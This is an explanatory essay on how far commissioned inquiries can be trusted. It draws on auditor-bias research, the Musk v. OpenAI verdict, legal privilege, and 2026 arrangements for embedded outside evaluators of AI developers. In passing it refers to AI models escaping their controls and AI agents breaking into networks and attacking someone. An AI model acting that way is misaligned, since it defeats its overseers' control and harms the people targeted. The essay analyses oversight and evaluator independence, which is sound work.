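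Later researchers could not reliably reproduce this famous result, which has an obvious parallel in the case of an executive with great strengths and glaring faults. Klein and colleagues put the custody problem to about 7,900 people in many countries for *Many Labs 2* (2018), which repeated 28 well-known psychology experiments. The two percentages for B added up to about 93%, a small effect in the opposite direction. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and Compatibility*, then repeated all eight of Shafir's problems with 1,026 people. Two problems matched his findings, two showed the opposite effect and four showed no effect. The average effect was almost exactly zero.

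Shafir's idea could still hold in a weaker form. The effect depends on how good and how bad B's qualities seem, and people now, or in another country, may react differently to a description written around 1990. But a bias that appears and disappears with details like these is a poor basis for predicting what a board or a law firm will do, and none of these studies tested professional investigators who spend weeks on the documents. The argument about the two thresholds doesn't depend on Shafir's experiment, because it holds even for investigators with no bias.

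### Musk v. OpenAI

The order in which a court takes up questions can determine which ones it answers. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years. In 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business and enriching themselves. He sought up to $134 billion and the removal of both men, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026).

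Shortly before the trial, OpenAI (2026) said in a court filing that four of the original 26 claims remained against the company and its executives. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had dismissed three claims that Musk brought for the benefit of OpenAI's nonprofit, because he had no *standing*, or legal right, to seek remedies on its behalf. Two fraud claims also dropped out before the jury began its work. The jurors had to consider whether the defendants had breached a charitable trust, which means misusing money given for a charitable purpose, whether they had unjustly enriched themselves, and whether Microsoft had aided the breach.

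MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury received a form with eight questions, starting with those about timing. To meet the *statute of limitations*, the legal deadline for suing, Musk must have learned of the alleged breach after August 2021, or after November 2021 for his claims against Microsoft. Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* goes through the form and shows how little of it the jurors had to fill in.

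| Issue on the form | Jury's answer |
|---|---|
| Was the charitable trust claim too late? | Yes |
| Did OpenAI's leaders or its nonprofit breach a charitable trust? | None |
| Was the unjust enrichment claim too late? | Yes |
| Did the defendants unjustly enrich themselves? | None |
| Did Microsoft aid a breach? | None |
| Did Musk wait unreasonably long, to the defendants' disadvantage? | None |
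| Did Musk's own misconduct bar his claims? | None |

The jurors answered yes to both questions about lateness, so they had to skip the others. They took less than two hours on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony.

The two sides seriously disputed whether Musk had met the deadline. OpenAI argued that his direct donations had ended in 2017 and that its for-profit arm dated from 2019, so for years he had known enough to sue. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove its limits on investors' profits. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to end the case on this ground before the trial, because the date was a disputed fact. The jurors rejected Musk's version of the dates.

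Afterwards both sides read more into the verdict than it contained. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts", and that OpenAI remained a mission-driven nonprofit. The jury had not answered any question about OpenAI's mission. Musk wrote that Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly stolen a charity and that the only question was when, but the jury hadn't found that either. Steven Molo, who represented Musk, was more accurate when he said there was no finding on the breach of charitable trust. *Jury in Musk, OpenAI trial files verdict form with US court* (2026), from the specialist news service MLex, summarised the verdict as a decision that OpenAI and its leaders "did not breach" the trust, although the jury had left that question blank.

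Savitt had a better point when he objected to people calling the decision technical. Deadlines exist because witnesses forget, documents disappear and people need to be able to plan without worrying about old disputes. He also argued that Musk, who had by then founded his own AI company, xAI, had held the claims back to use against a competitor. That would be a good reason to enforce a deadline strictly. But the deadline applies equally to good and bad claims, so missing it doesn't show whether Musk's claims were good.

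The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, who immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Musk announced the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, and no decision on an appeal had become public by early December 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) quotes Shari Diamond, a law professor, who said that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. That may help Musk less than it seems to, because appeals courts also give a lot of weight to a trial judge's own findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said substantial evidence supported the jury's finding and, as the German broadcaster DW reported, suggested that an appeal might be difficult because the issue was factual. Even if Musk won his appeal on the deadline, a court would still have to decide whether anyone had breached a trust.

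Jurors did hear evidence on that question, including hours of testimony about Altman's dismissal and return in 2023. Molo also confronted Brockman with a journal entry from OpenAI's early days that described starting a for-profit company without Musk as "morally bankrupt". No court has ruled on what this evidence proves. The trial also did not settle whether OpenAI's present structure serves the purpose donors gave money for. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of the business and formally controls it. The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that OpenAI is nevertheless a profit-seeking enterprise in practice and that its governance has significant weaknesses. Because Musk could not sue on the nonprofit's behalf, a challenge of that kind would more naturally come from a state attorney general, who is responsible for protecting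 charitable assets.

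## Does it matter who commissions and pays for the inquiry?

The party that commissions an inquiry usually chooses its mandate, its standard and the people who run it, and often pays them too. Researchers have measured how much this affects the verdict in pollution control, criminal justice, medicine and finance, by comparing investigators working for different sides or checking verdicts against the truth. None of the studies below involved an AI company. They point to several ways a commissioning party can influence an inquiry, some of which don't depend on payment.

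### Hope of repeat business

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, required heavily polluting factories to hire auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But each factory chose its own auditor and paid it directly. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

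Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator on 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest cities. They moved about half of the plants, chosen at random, to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
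- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings earned more.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also had the colleges check a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for particles in smoke, and 73% as just below it. In the repeat readings, 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limits.

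The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that had not hired them, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the whole result.

Under the old system, a clean report was also weak evidence that a plant was within the limits. The colleges found about 56% of readings within the limits, while the auditors reported about 84%. Even if auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one, only about two-thirds of their clean readings were true. Guessing "within the limits" without knowing anything about the plant would have been right 56% of the time. By the same calculation, up to 92% of clean readings were true under the new system.

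Pollution at the plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. (A standard deviation measures how widely values are spread.) Nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Accurate reports probably had the most effect on the dirtiest plants because the regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity in more than 70% of the cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but rarely did so for small violations.

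The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. The accuracy bonus probably helped, because reported pollution jumped when it began, but that evidence isn't experimental. Each year, about 30% of plants filed no audit. The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors in a longer one.

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, offer a historical comparison. The agencies used to charge investors for ratings, but Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's. After S&P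 switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that promised higher fees or had weaker credit, as one would expect if it was trying to please valuable customers.

However, lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) reports that agencies paid by issuers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors, and reinterprets their higher ratings as better informed. That is plausible, since a company that pays for a rating may also share more information. Payment by investors may also bias ratings. In a study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018), participants acting as raters leaned towards ratings that suited their investor client's position, although less so when the rated company had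 sophisticated investors who might check.

*Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) notes that S&P and Moody's have both settled with the U.S. government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities before the financial crisis. The evidence on ratings is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because nobody assigned the payment system at random or could measure a bond's true risk, but it suggests that changing who pays may replace one bias with another.

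### Unconscious loyalty

An investigator may favour a client even without thinking about future work. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' case files. They led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The experts then scored each offender on two standard scales for the risk of reoffending.

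Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The gap between the group averages was as large as 0.85 standard deviations, according to Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate an offender as more dangerous than a randomly chosen defence expert would about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference. The bias was larger on the scale that left more to the expert's judgment.

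The experiment doesn't completely separate loyalty from the hope of more work, because the experts believed the case was real and might have wanted to be hired for another. But they don't seem to have skewed their scores deliberately. The researchers later sent them the scores to compare, and according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still did not see the problem in themselves.

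Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 people with training in the subject, more than half of them students, to assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse. They told each one that they were working for the defence, the alleged victim's side or the court. The three groups rated the child's credibility about equally, but the defence group put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than the alleged victim's group did. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier teams that tried to create loyalty with letters from the hiring side, and only one of the teams succeeded.

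Loyalty therefore probably has a more reliable effect on which evidence an investigator stresses than on the final verdict. That still matters when the public sees only a short summary, because a summary consists of the evidence somebody chose to stress.

### Choosing a friendly investigator

The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that Murrie and colleagues had to deceive their experts because lawyers in real cases look for experts they expect to agree with them. A client can therefore get a favorable opinion by choosing the right expert, without changing anyone's mind.

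Experts also select themselves by deciding whose cases to accept. Neal asked 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty whom they would work for in a death penalty case. About 68% would work for either side or the court, and 20% would take no such cases. Another 9% would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, and this group opposed the death penalty more strongly than those willing to work for anyone. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. The 9% group had just 18 people, and the survey recorded stated intentions, so it shows that experts select themselves but not how much this changes verdicts.

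By a rough calculation, the choice of investigator can matter as much as the investigator's loyalty. If honest investigators differ in leniency along a bell curve, a company that could identify and hire the most lenient of three would on average get a verdict about 0.85 standard deviations more lenient than if it had chosen at random. That equals the largest gap between the two sides in the forensic experiment, although each investigator would be reporting exactly what she believed. In practice the company would gain less, because it can only guess how lenient an investigator will be from clues such as her earlier reports and whether her firm has worked for the company before, as Vinson & Elkins had for Enron.

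### Control of the question

Manufacturers pay for many of the trials that test their own drugs. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers on the effect of this sponsorship for Cochrane, an organisation that compiles medical evidence. Manufacturer-sponsored trials were about 27% more likely than others to report favourable results on whether the product worked. If 50 out of 100 other trials reported such results, about 64 out of 100 sponsored trials would. Sponsored trials were also about 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions.

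Sponsored trials looked no worse than others on the standard quality checks, so sloppy work doesn't seem to explain their favorable results. Those checks cover things like whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, and they can't catch a careful trial of a question that suits the sponsor. A company could compare its drug with a placebo when doctors already have a good treatment, or with too low a dose of a rival drug. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports that the reviewers listed the framing of questions as one possible route of influence, along with trial design, analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions.

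In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the trials sponsored by a drug company, the sponsor's drug came out ahead overall. Trials of the same two drugs could therefore reach opposite conclusions if different companies had paid for them. The reviewers identified the choice of doses and patients among the likely reasons.

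This also helps to answer an objection to the Cochrane review, which is that companies might pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, so sponsored results would be better without any bias. That can't explain why each of two drugs beats the other when its own maker pays, or why, in six of the papers, conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored trials than in other trials.

The Cochrane review compares trials that different people chose to run, so it can't separate the sponsor's influence from other differences between the trials. According to WONCA's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*, the reviewers could not combine the 19 papers on the size of a treatment's effect because those papers reported their data in different ways. The review is therefore better evidence that sponsorship makes favourable results more common than of how much sponsorship exaggerates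 a drug's benefit.

### Dependence on access

None of these studies measured investigators' dependence on access, which may matter more for AI than for drugs or factories. METR refuses payment from developers, which removes one motive for leniency, but it still needs the developer's permission each time it wants to study an unreleased model or internal logs.

An unpaid research group may depend more on a single developer than a paid auditor does on a single customer. An audit team in Gujarat could audit up to 15 plants a year, so a team with a full workload would lose about 7% of its work if it lost one customer. A research group that studies three leading AI developers would lose a third of its subject if one of them shut it out. Its staff could also lose research data, early knowledge of new models and their standing as insiders.

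A developer also depends on the outside group it invites, largely because the public trusts the group more than it trusts the developer. If the developer drops the group after a critical report, people may conclude that it did so because of the criticism. This risk protects well-known groups better than obscure ones, and only if the public finds out that the developer withdrew the invitation.

A developer can also provide both payment and access, as Anthropic does for the *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's. This access lets the assessor see more, but it also puts her in daily contact with colleagues whose work she has to judge. A public authority with a subpoena avoids this problem because it doesn't need the company's invitation.

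### Committees that don't always clear their colleagues

These pressures do not always lead company directors to clear their colleagues, though many American legal scholars used to think they did. When shareholders sue a company's executives or directors on the company's behalf, the board can form a *special litigation committee* to decide whether the company should pursue the claims, settle them or ask a court to dismiss them. Surveys of published court decisions in the 1980s found that only one committee in 44 had recommended pursuing the claims.

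In 2009 Myers, in *The Decisions of the Corporate Special Litigation Committees*, used companies' securities filings rather than published court opinions, and found 97 decisions from 1993 to 2006. The committees sought to dismiss the claims in 58 cases, settled in 29 and pursued the claims in 10. Published opinions had misled earlier scholars, because courts seldom publish opinions about settlements that nobody opposes. Twenty of the 58 dismissal decisions appeared in published cases, but only two of the 29 settlements did. The recoveries were more than token amounts. The median was 0.25% of the company's value when the committee settled and 0.75% when it pursued the claims, or $2.5 million and $7.5 million for a company worth $1 billion.

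Krishnan, Solomon and Thomas, in *An Empirical Study of Special Litigation Committees*, were less reassured by a larger sample of 384 cases from 1990 to 2015. Committees recommended dismissal in 43% of the cases and settling or pursuing the claims in only 12%, while many filed no report. Yet 40% of the cases settled, for a median of about $6 million, which the researchers took as a sign that committees had opposed claims that were worth something. Committees also recommended dismissal more often in states where judges examine their decisions least. If the lawsuits are similar from state to state, as the researchers assume, some committees were harder on their colleagues because a judge might review their decisions.

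Neither study had an equivalent of the engineering colleges' second reading, so we can't tell how many of the lawsuits deserved dismissal, or whether a dismissal rate of 60% is too high or too low. Myers also counted a case as settled even if the committee settled only one claim against one person, and companies that disclose more in their filings may have more conscientious directors. Even so, his data show that such committees don't always protect their colleagues.

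Whoever commissions an inquiry may also want a finding against the accused. A legal treatise that Myers cites suggests that committees may be more willing to pursue claims after control of the company has changed hands, when the accused may no longer be colleagues. The forensic experts leaned toward whichever side they thought had hired them. A board that has fallen out with its chief executive might therefore get an unduly harsh report from its law firm, while a board that wants to keep him might get an unduly lenient one.

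### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Researchers have tested only a few of the remedies that people recommend.

| Remedy | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment, central payment, re-checks and accuracy bonuses together | Field experiment in Gujarat | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance |
| Accuracy bonuses alone | Timing of the bonuses in the same experiment | Probably helped |
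| A structured method for weighing rival explanations | Experiment by Otzipka and Volbert | No significant effect on ratings or on the choice of evidence |
| Charging the users of a verdict instead of its subject | History of bond ratings and an experiment with investor clients | Lower ratings, but a possible bias towards the new client |
| Closer review by a judge | Comparison of American states by Krishnan and colleagues | Fewer recommendations to dismiss where review is stricter |
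| Limits on how long an auditor may serve one client | Already in force in Gujarat before the experiment | Did not prevent widespread false reports |

The structured method, which had participants compare competing explanations in a table, failed. Otzipka and Volbert had fewer participants than planned, so they could have missed a small benefit. The result is still discouraging, because training and checklists are the easiest remedies for a company to adopt. The remedies that worked best changed who chose the investigators and whether anyone checked them.

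Gujarat's regulator acted on the results. According to 3ie (2019), a nonprofit that supported the research, it approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* explains that software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits which plant.

American policymakers have been more cautious. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates U.S. financial markets, supported making companies change their auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it in the 2002 reform that followed the Enron scandal. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to charge upfront, so that an issuer could not withhold payment until it saw the rating it wanted. The idea is sensible, but the agreement wasn't set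 up as an experiment. A central fund for AI inquiries, with a public body assigning the investigators, remains a proposal.

### How far do these results carry over to AI companies?

Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for outside audits has the conflict of interest they studied, but they warn that their results may not apply to other industries. Cheating is probably less widespread among large law firms than it was among the auditors in Gujarat. Those auditors charged less than an honest audit costs, whereas a large law firm is well paid for its time and would risk its licence and reputation if it invented evidence.

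The remedy would be easier to copy for some AI inquiries than for others. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model helps with cyberattacks, much as the colleges repeated the pollution readings, if the developer keeps the same version of the model. Repeating a test can't check a judgment about whether an executive was candid in a conversation three years ago. Random assignment also needs a large pool of investigators. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer groups can competently examine the most advanced AI models. Where investigators take a long time to learn a client's systems, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for several years at a time.

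Better information might also lead to less change at AI companies than it did at factories. The dirtiest factories cleaned up because a regulator could cut off their electricity. The White House accord is nonbinding and carries no such penalty, even if an auditor accurately reports a serious failing.

The forensic experiment is relevant to most AI inquiries, which rely heavily on judgment. No scoring manual defines when an executive has "misled" a board or when a risk is "low", and the experts in the experiment leaned further towards their client on the scale that gave them more discretion. But each expert worked alone, while law firms and research groups work in teams whose members can challenge one another. Inquiries are likely to lean somewhat towards the client, though these experiments don't show how much.

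The drug trials are the closest parallel to paid tests of AI models. A developer could ask an outside group whether its new model is more dangerous than its previous one, instead of whether the new model is dangerous. If the previous model was already dangerous, the group could test the new one well, truthfully answer no, and still give the public a false sense of safety. Raising or removing the group's fee would not fix this.

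The committees in Myers's data resemble a board's inquiry into its own chief executive, but they worked under pressure that such an inquiry may not face. Shareholders had already sued, their lawyers could object, and a judge could reject the committee's request. Judges refused 10 of the 32 dismissal requests they ruled on. If stricter judges make for stricter committees, as Krishnan and colleagues found, directors who report to nobody outside the company are likely to be more lenient than those Myers studied.

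## Who decides what the public may read?

Several people can leave out something investigators learned before the public reads the findings. Suppose a law firm interviews 30 people about how an AI company released a model, and one engineer says that a manager ignored two warnings. The lawyers may not write this down, or they may put it in their notes but not in their report because nobody else confirmed it. The board may keep the report private, publish it with that passage blacked out (a *redaction*), or publish only a summary. Whoever writes the summary, often the company's own lawyers and press staff, may consider the warnings too minor to include.

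The investigators control their notes and report, and the commissioning party normally controls everything after that. A black bar shows readers that something is missing, but a summary could truthfully state that the company completed every required test before release and leave readers with no reason to suspect that anyone had ignored a warning. If the lawyers never wrote the remark down, a court can't recover it from their files, though it could still question the engineer.

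### How legal privilege works

American law lets companies keep much of a law firm's inquiry secret. The main precedent is the Supreme Court's 1981 decision in *Upjohn v. United States*. In 1976 accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug manufacturer, had paid foreign officials to win business. Upjohn's general counsel sent a confidential questionnaire to the company's managers abroad and, with outside lawyers, interviewed them and 33 other employees. The company told the authorities about some of the payments. The IRS, the federal tax authority, then demanded the completed questionnaires and the interview notes.

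A lower court had held that the privilege covered only the senior managers who could act on the lawyers' advice. The Supreme Court rejected this test, because lawyers can't advise a company without knowing the facts, and junior staff are often the ones who know them. The privilege can therefore cover what any employee tells the company's lawyers in confidence, at the company's direction, so that the company can get legal advice.

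The privilege protects what people say to the lawyers, not the facts. The IRS could still ask Upjohn's managers whether they had paid anyone, but not what they had told the lawyers. The privilege belongs to the company, not to the employee. Lawyers therefore usually begin an interview with an "Upjohn warning", explaining that they represent the company and that it may pass on whatever the employee tells them. The engineer in the example can't stop her employer from giving her interview to a prosecutor or make it publish the interview.

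Privilege allows secrecy but doesn't require it. Stanford's trustees published a detailed report on their president, and any company can do the same.

### How a company can lose the privilege

The privilege covers only confidential communications, so a company that voluntarily shares one with an outsider usually loses the protection against everyone. If an AI developer gives its law firm's report to the Federal Trade Commission to earn goodwill, shareholders who sue the developer can probably get the report too. Some companies have argued for *selective waiver*, which would let them show a report to the government and still withhold it from everyone else. One federal appeals court accepted this idea in 1978, but most others that have considered it have rejected it.

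A separate rule, the *work-product* doctrine, protects material, such as interview notes, that lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. A company keeps this protection if it shares the notes with a friendly party but loses it if it shares them with an adversary.

*SEC v. Herrera* (2017) tested whether lawyers could avoid this by speaking to an agency instead of handing over documents. The cable manufacturer General Cable had hired the law firm Morgan Lewis to look into accounting errors in Brazil, and the firm's lawyers described 12 witness interviews orally to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC later sued former General Cable executives, who demanded the interview notes for their defence. Jonathan Goodman, a federal magistrate judge in Miami, ordered the firm to produce them. He saw little difference between delivering notes and reading out their substance to an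 agency that was investigating the company. Sharing information with the company's auditor, Deloitte, did not forfeit the protection, because Deloitte was not an adversary.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it gave lawyers a reason to speak to authorities only in general terms. The executives were the ones who wanted the notes, which shows that secrecy can also hurt the accused.

Publishing a summary carries a similar risk. In 2016 Baylor University in Texas published 13 pages of findings from an inquiry into how it had handled reports of sexual assault. Pepper Hamilton, the law firm that ran the inquiry, had briefed the regents orally and wrote no full report. When former students sued, a federal judge ruled in 2017 that Baylor had given up attorney-client privilege over the inquiry by publishing so much about it, although the work-product rule still protected some of the lawyers'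 material.

A summary detailed enough for readers to check may give people suing the company access to its lawyers' files, while a two-sentence verdict reveals almost nothing. A cautious lawyer will therefore tend to recommend the two-sentence verdict, which is less useful to the public, even if the company has nothing to hide.

This also explains why lawyers sometimes report to a board orally. The privilege covers an oral briefing no better than a written report, but if the privilege fails or a director leaks, there is no document to hand over. The drawback is that directors who join later can't read the findings, those who were present may remember them differently, and nobody can check the company's public summary against a written report. The law firm that reviewed Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI reportedly briefed the directors orally and wrote no report.

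Hiring technical experts through a law firm doesn't guarantee secrecy either. After a hacker stole the data of about 100 million Americans from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from Mandiant, a security company. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed much the same report for business reasons anyway. An AI developer that asks experts to explain why its agents attacked somebody could face the same argument.

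### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Secrecy can protect others besides the company. Witnesses speak more freely if their names won't be published. An employee whom the lawyers suspected and then cleared shouldn't have to see the allegation in print. A full account of how an AI system broke into a network could help somebody repeat the attack, at least until the network's owners fix the flaw. A description of how one developer speeds up its research could help its competitors do the same, which might spread the danger that worried the reviewers.

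Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training. Companies also want to avoid lawsuits, embarrassment and a lower share price, though they rarely give these as reasons.

A company can have both honest and selfish reasons for the same redaction. For example, how fast its models are improving is a trade secret, but it also matters a great deal to how dangerous they may soon become. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person familiar with past dealings with the labs, who said this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

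A rough way to separate the motives is to ask whether the company would show the information to someone unlikely to misuse it, such as a regulator or an evaluator bound by confidentiality. A company that worries only about competitors should usually agree. If it refuses, it may be hiding something, although it may also fear a leak.

### The promises of September 2026

Outside evaluators of AI are rarely the company's lawyers, so contracts usually determine what they may publish. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess its training processes as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place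 inside banks. The comparison is too favorable, because Anthropic invited its evaluators and can stop inviting them, which a bank can't do with its supervisors.

Amodei also gave a good reason for the change. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but he admitted that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). According to Reuters, he said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

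### Faculty and the question of payment

On 18 September Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI firm owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's work includes testing models' safeguards and *red-teaming* models, or attacking them to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work.

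Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic pays Accenture, which creates a conflict of interest. Disclosing the conflict is better than hiding it but doesn't reduce it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the company itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Pooled funding would resemble the central fund that paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

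Accenture has annual revenue of about $70 billion. If Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, which the announcement doesn't claim, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of that revenue. But Faculty, the Accenture subsidiary whose staff write the reports, is far smaller and could depend on the contract much more.

A less obvious problem is that Accenture also sells Anthropic's technology. In December 2025 the two companies announced a joint business group to bring Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to large companies, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use it. A harsh report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It is at least debatable whether Accenture meets that test.

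### The experts' letter

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 AI experts, including the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, published a letter about the conditions for embedded evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of groups that test AI systems, organised it. According to *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026), the letter proposed that evaluators examine AI systems, incidents of real-world harm, and how companies train, deploy, oversee and safeguard their models.

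The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists the conditions:

- The same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as an internal assessor has
- Access to the board and other governing bodies
- Freedom to publish results
- Protection from retaliation
- Evaluators with different perspectives and specialities at each company

Access to the board matters because an evaluator who can speak only to managers has to take her criticism to the people she is criticising. Using several kinds of evaluator makes it harder for a company to choose one friendly firm. The condition on retaliation is the hardest to enforce, since a company can always give another reason for not renewing a contract.

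The organisers had an interest in the outcome, since the forum's members, including METR, would presumably do much of the work the letter asks for. But that gives more reason to question how many evaluators a company needs than to question whether evaluators should be free to publish. David Duvenaud, a signatory who used to lead an alignment evaluations team at Anthropic, told Vennavally-Rao that companies should not be "grading their own homework" on catastrophic risks.

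### What the companies asked for in private

While the companies were making these promises, they were negotiating for narrower terms. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), a summary of that story, reports that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. The account relies on a few unnamed people, and the final contracts may differ from what the companies sought in negotiations. But the companies' replies confirmed that both wanted some control.

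Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods and findings, and decide what to publish. It keeps a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. New firms do make mistakes, so it is reasonable for Anthropic to read their drafts, but it could send comments and leave the decision to the firms. A right of approval is hard to reconcile with publication "without editorial control". It also applies to the evaluators in the weakest position to resist it, and Faculty, which Anthropic had chosen only weeks earlier, seems to be one of them.

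Anthropic's description of its established evaluators was also too generous. METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, and on 20 October it published another review, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to write it before the new arrangements, and they disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto it or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, so its reply to Reuters is consistent with what it did but not with the terms of the review.

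According to Stan, OpenAI replied that it wasn't seeking the right to approve entire reports. It usually cuts confidential details, and evaluators may disclose that it made large cuts. This rule is milder, but it leaves open who decides which cuts count as large. Deleting a single number, such as how often a model escaped its controls, could change a report more than deleting ten pages of background.

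The talks also covered ways to stop evaluators from carrying secrets to competitors, which according to Reuters included having company employees watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. The fear of leaks is reasonable, but an engineer may be less willing to describe a problem while a colleague listens. A ban on working at two labs would be expensive for a small organisation. METR put six people at Anthropic, so teams of that size at the four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, would need 24 people. If the ban covered whole organisations as well as individuals, no evaluator could compare the companies from the inside.

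Reuters saw one contract that, according to Stan, states that the labs already using it allow evaluators to publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, it would be hard to argue that a developer can't operate without strict control.

### What Anthropic and METR agreed

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto METR's conclusions. EconoTimes (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, added that Anthropic could still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

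METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information. This right is broad, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used the right and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on what Anthropic had removed.

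| Arrangement | Company's power over the text | What the evaluator may reveal about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of 20 October, on earlier terms | Veto, and redaction of any part | That Anthropic cut nothing |
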